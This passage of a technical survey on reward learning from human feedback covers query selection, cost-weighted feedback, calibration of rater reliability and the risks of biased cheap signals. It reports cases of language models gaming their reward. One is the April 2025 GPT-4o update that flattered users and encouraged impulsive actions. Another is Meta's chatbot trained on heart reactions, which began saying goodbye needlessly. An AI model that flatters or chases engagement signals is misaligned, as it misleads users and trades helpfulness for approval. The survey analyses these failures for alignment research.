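where Cᵢ is the cost and κ says how many bits a unit of cost is worth. Division gives the information per second used in the break-even rule. Subtraction also indicates when to stop, because eventually every question has a negative score. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes an algorithm that stops once new questions are no longer worth asking.

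The best question to ask can depend on how long each one takes to answer. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely. A 10-second comparison favours the right one with probability 0.73 and yields 0.16 bits of information. A 60-second demonstration favours it with probability 0.95 and yields 0.71 bits. The demonstration yields more information in total, but the comparison yields more per second (0.016 bits against 0.012).

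This calculation covers only the next question. Over a full minute, the demonstration would have been the better choice. Six such comparisons take just as long, but they yield 0.61 bits in total because the information they provide partly overlaps.

Information gain can also select questions that people find discouraging. A ranking is hardest to predict when all the options have the same estimated reward. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that even once the estimate is nearly right, the robot keeps showing options that have little to do with what the person wants, so the person sees no improvement although the robot has learned a lot.

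### INQUIRE

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, applied information gain to four types of question: demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and approval of a single behaviour. Before each question, the system finds the most informative version of each type, then picks the type with the highest

IGᵢ / log(Cᵢ).

The researchers set the costs by hand at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for an approval. The formula divides information by the logarithm of the cost, which weakens the effect of these differences. A demonstration costs four times as much as an approval, but its divisor is only 1.9 times as large. This ratio also depends on the units. Doubling every cost would lower it to 1.6, whereas if the formula divided by the cost itself, the ratio would be 4 in any units.

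Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the system on simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings. When the system did not account for the cost of each type of question, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, much as Jeon and colleagues had found. In a problem without demonstrations, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and then for comparisons. When it accounted for costs, it asked for more approvals.

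On average, the system learned better than systems that asked only one type of question and better than one that always asked for three demonstrations before comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when all 20 questions started from the same situation, where repeated demonstrations are nearly identical. However, the simulated teacher always gave the best available answer, and the system used the same β for every type of question. Real people are less consistent, and a wrong β can lead the system to ask the wrong questions.

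### Asking about unintended damage

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, also choose the situation to ask about and allow for people not answering. Their robot already has a reward for its task, such as reaching a goal quickly. The designer specifies this primary reward, so the robot doesn't learn it from comparisons. Human feedback supplies only a penalty for unintended damage, such as breaking a vase on the way:

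R(s, a) = θ₁ · task reward + θ₂ · learned penalty.

The weights θ₁ and θ₂ are fixed, and both were 1 in the experiments. The task reward already specifies where the robot should go, so the feedback only needs to identify harmful actions.

The robot can use seven formats:

- approval or disapproval of an action
- approval with the severity of any damage
- corrections while the robot acts
- corrections with the severity of the damage
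- a choice of the safer of two actions
- a demonstration, which the robot compares with its own plan
- gaze, which the robot compares with the results of its actions.

The system converts every answer into a label of no damage, mild damage or severe damage. A classifier learns from these labels and predicts the damage in situations nobody has judged. The conversion can introduce errors. If an answer doesn't state the severity, the system labels any unacceptable action as severe. If both actions in a choice are safe, the simulated person picks one at random and the system labels the other as harmful.

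In each round, the system first chooses which situations to ask about. It groups similar situations, such as those with a vase on a carpet, then measures how far the latest feedback in each group differed from the classifier's earlier predictions. It uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Groups with larger differences get more questions, but every group gets at least one.

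Next, the system picks the format f with the highest

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε)).

Here ψ(f) is the chance that the person answers in format f, and C(f) is the time or effort an answer takes. V_f is the KL divergence that remains after the classifier has learned from the feedback. In a workshop version, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2024), Anand and Saisubramanian explain that a lower V_f means the format helped more, which is why the formula divides by it. The last term favours formats the system has rarely received. In that term, t is the current round number, n_f is the number of answers received in format f, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

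Suppose corrections have a ψ of 0.5, a V of 0.1 and a cost of 4, while approvals have 0.9, 0.5 and 1. The first term is 1.25 for corrections and 1.8 for approvals. If the robot has received one correction and eight approvals by round 10, the last term adds 1.52 for corrections and 0.54 for approvals. Corrections then have the higher total, 2.77 to 2.34.

After each answer, the system retrains the classifier, updates its estimates and starts another round, until it has spent its budget. Unlike the expected information gain described above, V_f measures how well the classifier reproduces the feedback, so a format that only confirms existing predictions can also score well.

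Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated environments. In a city, crossing grass did mild damage, or severe damage if the grass had puddles. In a room, breaking a vase was mild on carpet and severe on a hard floor. In a third, a robot could avoid damage by wrapping a box before pushing it through a hazard zone. In the Atari game *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road, the feedback came from recorded human play and gaze.

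The method limited damage about as well as the alternatives, or better. The alternatives included always using the cheapest format, always using the format most likely to get an answer, asking about random situations, and choosing formats by information gain with an estimated β, as Ghosal and colleagues had proposed. The table shows the average cost of finishing the task, where each action costs 1.

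| Agent | City | Vase | Box | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores damage | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 61,661 |
| Information gain with estimated β | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 | 71,717 |
| Anand and Saisubramanian | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 1,727 |
| Knows the true penalty | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 | 3,760 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that the method doesn't substantially affect task performance. But in the vase task, its cost was 75% higher than that of the agent that ignored damage and 16% higher than that of the agent that knew the true penalty. In *Freeway*, avoiding damage also helps with the task, because cars knock the chicken back when they hit it.

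Corrections were the best single format, but they require constant supervision. Combining formats generally helped, though demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box task and after them in the vase task. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the robot has accurate estimates of how much effort each format takes and how likely the user is to answer in it, and that all answers are correct. They haven't yet tested these assumptions with users.

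### Planning ahead and directing attention

A question's value may depend on tasks that come later. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed COIL, which plans questions over a sequence of tasks to minimise human effort. The robot can ask a person to teach it a skill, state a preference or help with the current task. Teaching a skill can be worthwhile even if it takes longer than helping once, because the robot may need that skill again. One method they compared with COIL weighs information gain against cost, and needs a conversion factor to put the two on the same scale.

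*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reduces people's effort by telling them which feature to look at. The robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people often neglect some features. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its estimate for the neglected feature, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. When it then chooses comparisons by information gain, it favours ones that differ in distance from the person.

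In simulations, these changes improved results by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with starting from the uncorrected demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and an explanation naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward, but only the explanation reduced participants' reported workload. The researchers told the system which feature was neglected, so the study tested the system's questions but not its ability to identify that feature.

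Merker and colleagues also compared these workload ratings with those of 12 other people who had given demonstrations by physically guiding a robot arm. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Average overall workload differed less, with 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, and this difference could have been due to chance.

Focusing on one feature can eventually make results worse. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, results with explanations improved for the first few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. Some participants noticed the same problem. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to weigh all the features together.

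## When the cheap signal makes the reward model worse

The break-even rule for follow-up questions assumes that the system interprets every answer correctly. If it doesn't, adding a signal can make the reward model worse than training on comparisons alone. Cheap signals are especially risky because they are usually plentiful, so even slightly wrong ones can outweigh a small amount of good data.

### Volume and bias

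Suppose a designer wants to estimate a single number, such as how much better one style of answer is than another. There are 1,000 primary measurements, which are right on average, and 100,000 cheap ones, which are too high by 0.1 on average. Each measurement has a variance of 1. The mean squared error of an average is its squared bias plus its variance:

primary data alone: 0² + 1/1,000 = 0.001

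cheap data alone: 0.1² + 1/100,000 = 0.01001.

Pooling everything gives the cheap data 99% of the weight. The designer could instead average each kind separately and give the cheap average a weight w:

error = (1 − w)² · 0.001 + w² · 0.01001.

| Weight on the cheap average | How the designer might arrive at it | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignoring the cheap data | 0.00100 |
| 0.02 | Believing that the bias is 0.2 | 0.00096 |
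| 0.09 | Knowing that the bias is 0.1 | 0.00091 |
| 0.28 | Believing that the bias is 0.05 | 0.00132 |
| 0.99 | Pooling all the measurements | 0.0098 |

Pooling makes the error nearly ten times as large as it is with the primary measurements alone. Even the best weight lowers the primary-only error by only 9%, the same reduction that 100 more primary measurements would give. A million cheap measurements would hardly help more, because extra cheap data reduces the variance but leaves the bias at 0.1.

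The table also shows that trusting the cheap data too much does more harm than trusting it too little. The designer can estimate the bias by comparing the two averages, but the standard error of that difference is 0.03, so an estimate of 0.05 or 0.15 would be unsurprising. Subtracting the estimated bias from the cheap average doesn't help either, because the result is the primary average.

With only 10 primary measurements, the primary data alone would have an error of 0.1, and pooling would lower it to 0.01. Pooling starts to increase the error at about 100 primary measurements, so a biased signal can help early in a project and hurt later if nobody reduces its weight.

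### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

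For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three.

OpenAI's account shows that the update included the thumbs signal and that the resulting model was more sycophantic, but not that the signal caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and didn't report the weights of the reward signals or any test that removed one change and kept the others.

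Thumbs ratings are a form of critique, so they could train a reward model on their own. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the case is an example of bad weighting, not insufficient feedback.

The checks before the release also had a gap. OpenAI judges trials with users partly by thumbs ratings, so the trials would tend to share any bias in the training signal. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

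### A heart reaction at three different weights

Meta ran a cleaner experiment on its own chatbot, where users can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight on the Love reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

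| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every turn. Both models trained on the reaction also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is the same causal confusion as in the robot experiments, because farewells accompanied satisfaction but didn't cause it.

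The Love reward model predicted Love reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in real Love reactions across ten earlier language models. But Love reactions measure only part of what people want. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely react with Love when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly reduced the problem with refusals.

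To limit this problem, they tried several weights and kept the one with an acceptable trade-off. They considered 0.1 a healthy balance, although the estimate of the gain at that weight is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. They also suggest counting the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would make it harder for a cheerful goodbye to make up for an unhelpful answer.

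### What a missing reaction means

Only about 0.1% of messages in Meta's chatbot receive a heart, so the other 99.9% must include many that people liked. Treating all of those messages as failures trains the reward model to predict which messages people react to, not which ones they prefer.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate the two. In their model, a person copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy that sort of answer:

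P(copied) = P(liked) · P(inclined to copy).

Suppose people like 60% of factual answers and 60% of conversational replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like but only one in twenty of the conversational replies they like, so the copy rates are 30% and 3%. A reward model trained on copies would strongly favour factual answers, although people like both kinds equally often. Among the answers nobody copied, people liked 43% of the factual ones and 59% of the conversational ones, so no single correction for missing reactions would suit both.

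The method trains two networks, one to estimate each probability. For each answer without a reaction, it uses both estimates to calculate how likely it is that the person liked the answer. The researchers prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct.

That condition is hard to meet because copy rates give only the product of the two probabilities. A rate of 30% could also mean that people like half of the answers and copy 60% of those. Telling these cases apart would require some explicit ratings or a firm assumption about who copies what. The tests used existing preference datasets with simulated copying, so they don't show how well the correction works on real users.

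Sometimes the training pipeline removes the negative examples. Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls before training, so its coding agent wasn't penalized for making them. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

### Where the bias comes from

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and found a more complicated pattern than ordinary users rewarding flattery and trained annotators not rewarding it. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers played the part of the user. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often people preferred the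 more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Comparisons | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +8.6 points | +10.6 points | +1.5 points |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs on valid claims, where agreeing is right. But a reward model could still learn from those claims that agreement is good in general. On invalid moral claims, the three datasets differ so much that the bias seems to depend on who answers and what they are asked to judge. The size of the bias in one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its size in another. Nor is it safe to assume that a comparison dataset will limit sycophancy just because comparisons are the primary feedback.

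User feedback can also help, particularly when it includes more than approval. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used both the content of users' replies, such as a request for clarification, and whether the replies were positive. This helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and webcam gaze from 59 people as they read language models' answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%.

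### Overestimating reliability

Even an unbiased signal can make the reward model worse if the system gives it too much weight. In the Bayesian formulas, that means setting the rationality coefficient β too high.

Suppose someone answers five comparisons and gets four right and one wrong. The options in each pair differ by 2 under their true reward. If their β is 1, they make a mistake on 12% of such pairs, so one error in five is not unusual. A wrong candidate reward happens to fit all five answers, but it puts the chosen option ahead by only 0.1 each time.

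| Assumed β | Odds after the five answers |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 to 1 for the true reward |
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 for the true reward |
| 5 | About 2,100 to 1 for the wrong reward |

With a β of 5, the system assigns almost zero probability to a mistake on such a clear pair, so it favors any reward under which the choice was correct. With a β of 0.2, it reaches the right conclusion with slightly less confidence.

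Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations where a robot moved across a grid of coloured tiles and had to learn each colour's value. They prove that after a mistaken answer, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially towards zero as the assumed β rises. They recommend choosing a lower value when β is uncertain.

They also state, too strongly, that if the person makes no errors, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the system assumes. If the chosen option scores 1 higher than the alternative under the true reward and 2 higher under another candidate, then with a β of 1 the choice has a probability of 0.73 under the true reward and 0.88 under the other candidate. Underestimating β can therefore distort the estimated sizes of rewards. It did so in their simulations, though the robot's decisions were hardly worse.

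### Calibrating β

To measure β, Ghosal and colleagues collect feedback on a known reward, such as a table of points for the colours, and pick the β that makes the answers most probable. If all the options differ by 1, this is

β = log(number of right answers / number of wrong answers).

Someone who gets 16 out of 20 right has an estimated β of 1.4. The simulations used 20 calibration answers for each type of feedback, and learning with the estimated β worked about as well as learning with the true one.

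A short calibration can overestimate β, which is the more harmful error. If someone answers all 20 questions correctly, the estimate is infinite, and their first mistake afterwards could rule out the true reward. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one lowers the estimate to 3.0. Calibration may also be easier than the real task, because following a points table takes less judgment than working out what one wants.

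A fitted β can partly make up for some systematic errors. In one simulation, people were short-sighted and paid too much attention to extreme rewards. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random, regret was 0.37 with a default β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the system knew the exact biases. But fitting β didn't help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen, and it barely helped with emergency stops from short-sighted people. A lower β only makes the system less confident, and doesn't give it any information about the direction of a person's bias.

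### How a wrong β leads to the wrong questions

Information gain depends on β, so a system with a wrong estimate of people's reliability will also choose its questions badly. In the cost example from the previous section, a demonstration favoured the right reward with probability 0.95 and yielded 0.71 bits. If the person demonstrates so clumsily that the true probability is 0.6, the demonstration yields only 0.03 bits, less than the 0.16 bits from a comparison. A system that assumes 0.95 would still request the demonstration and then give it far too much weight.

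Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person whose true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, while the default system assumed 1 for all three. Using the right values to choose the questions mattered especially here, because comparisons were much more reliable than the system assumed. In a second test, the system assumed a β of 10 and the true values were between 0.1 and 1. There, using the right values to interpret the answers mattered more than using them to choose the questions.

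Even when β is the same for every type of feedback, its size affects which type is best. Reliable people convey the most information through demonstrations, since they choose from every possible path, while unreliable people convey more through comparisons because the system can limit the choice to two informative options. The usual advice to begin with demonstrations and continue with comparisons may therefore fail for people who find the controls difficult.

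In a study with the same coloured grid, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. For demonstrations, they steered a marker with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and it kept sliding if they didn't press anything. The researchers estimated β from four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth.

Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02), which the researchers had deliberately made hard. It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system chose between the two types (p = 0.0001). Each person contributed five of the 35 trials, so the p-values may exaggerate the evidence. The study didn't include stops.

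### Whether people know what moved them

Reliability is harder to establish for importance answers, because nobody can observe the true reason for a choice. *Aligning to Illusions* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist.

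In the later choice-blindness experiments of Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes swapped in the other face before asking them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* found a similar rate with AI responses, where participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a response that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

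Most of the reasons were not like that, however.

| Reason given after a swap | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Reports that this is not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Fits the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly defended the wrong response. The page for reasons also showed one response without the other, which made the swap harder to notice. The experiment shows that people can invent a specific reason and believe it, but it doesn't measure how often they do so when nobody has swapped their choice. The vague reasons are a separate problem, because a comment such as "Good response. I like it" doesn't identify any feature of the response.

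Other evidence is much more favourable. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and weights fitted to the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision researchers had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

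People may have remembered their choices and worked out the weights from them. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed all of a person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people seem to know something about their reasons that observers couldn't infer from their choices.

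The conditions were favourable, though, because a table listed every attribute and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they chose. People also summarised 100 choices at the end rather than explaining each one. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no personal characteristic the researchers measured predicted who would be accurate. Only about 40% of people weighed and added up the attributes as a linear reward assumes. Many of the others used a shortcut, such as choosing based on a single attribute.

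The two bodies of evidence are compatible. People deliberately considered the differences between the homes, whereas the position of the stockings affected people without their noticing. Importance answers should therefore be most reliable for features that people examine on purpose, such as the speed of a car. They are poor at revealing the influence of position, length or tone. If an annotator picks the longer response out of habit and says it was more accurate, the stated reason raises the weight on accuracy even though accuracy didn't decide the choice.

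Calibration is less helpful here than for comparisons. If researchers supply the reasons, as in the mushroom study, β would measure how well people repeat a known rule, and would probably be too high for reasons people have to work out themselves. It is safer to check whether the reasons a person gives for some choices help predict their other choices. An "I don't know" option also lets people avoid inventing a reason, although Basu and colleagues' results with skipped questions suggest that the system shouldn't try to plan for that answer.

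### Testing whether the addition helps

The most direct safeguard is to set aside some primary feedback before training. A designer can then train several reward models on the rest, giving the extra signal a different weight in each, including zero. The designer can use one part of the held-out feedback to choose the weight and a separate part to compare the chosen model with the one trained without the extra signal. If the chosen model isn't better, the designer can drop the signal.

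Detecting small improvements takes a lot of held-out data. If two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs, the difference in their accuracy on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so a gain of 2 points would be barely distinguishable from chance.

Measuring accuracy can also miss much of the damage. *Aligning to Illusions* reversed some of the labels in a preference dataset, trained reward models on it and measured their accuracy on unchanged labels. For the smaller of two models, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But reversing 16% halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. A smaller gap doesn't by itself change which answer scores higher, but it gives this reward less influence on the total if the designer adds it to other rewards.

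Errors on close pairs did the most harm. When the researchers reversed the 30% of labels where a reward model's scores for the two responses were closest, the new model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original. Reversing the 30% where the scores were furthest apart changed the ranking of only 23%. People are also most likely to be unsure of their reasons on close pairs, so a supplementary signal should probably have less weight there.

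In the same work, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were reversed, a model trained on the original labels rated the chosen answers no better than random ones. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. Designers therefore need to judge the answers with something other than the reward model that selected them.

Testing a supplementary signal with language model judges could also lead a designer to reject a signal that works. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models revise answers with and without users' feedback. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the answers' problems more often, but language model judges frequently preferred the versions that hadn't fixed them.

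Held-out comparisons have a similar weakness if they share the bias of the extra signal. Votes from Chatbot Arena would be a poor test of whether thumbs ratings encourage agreement with invalid moral claims, because the votes also favour such agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for valid and invalid claims, and a held-out set can be divided the same way. For response times, the equivalent would be to test long and short answers separately.

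Even with a good test of the reward model, the agent trained on it needs to be tested too, as the failures of Tien and colleagues' robots showed. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over concerns about the model's behaviour, even when trials with users look good.
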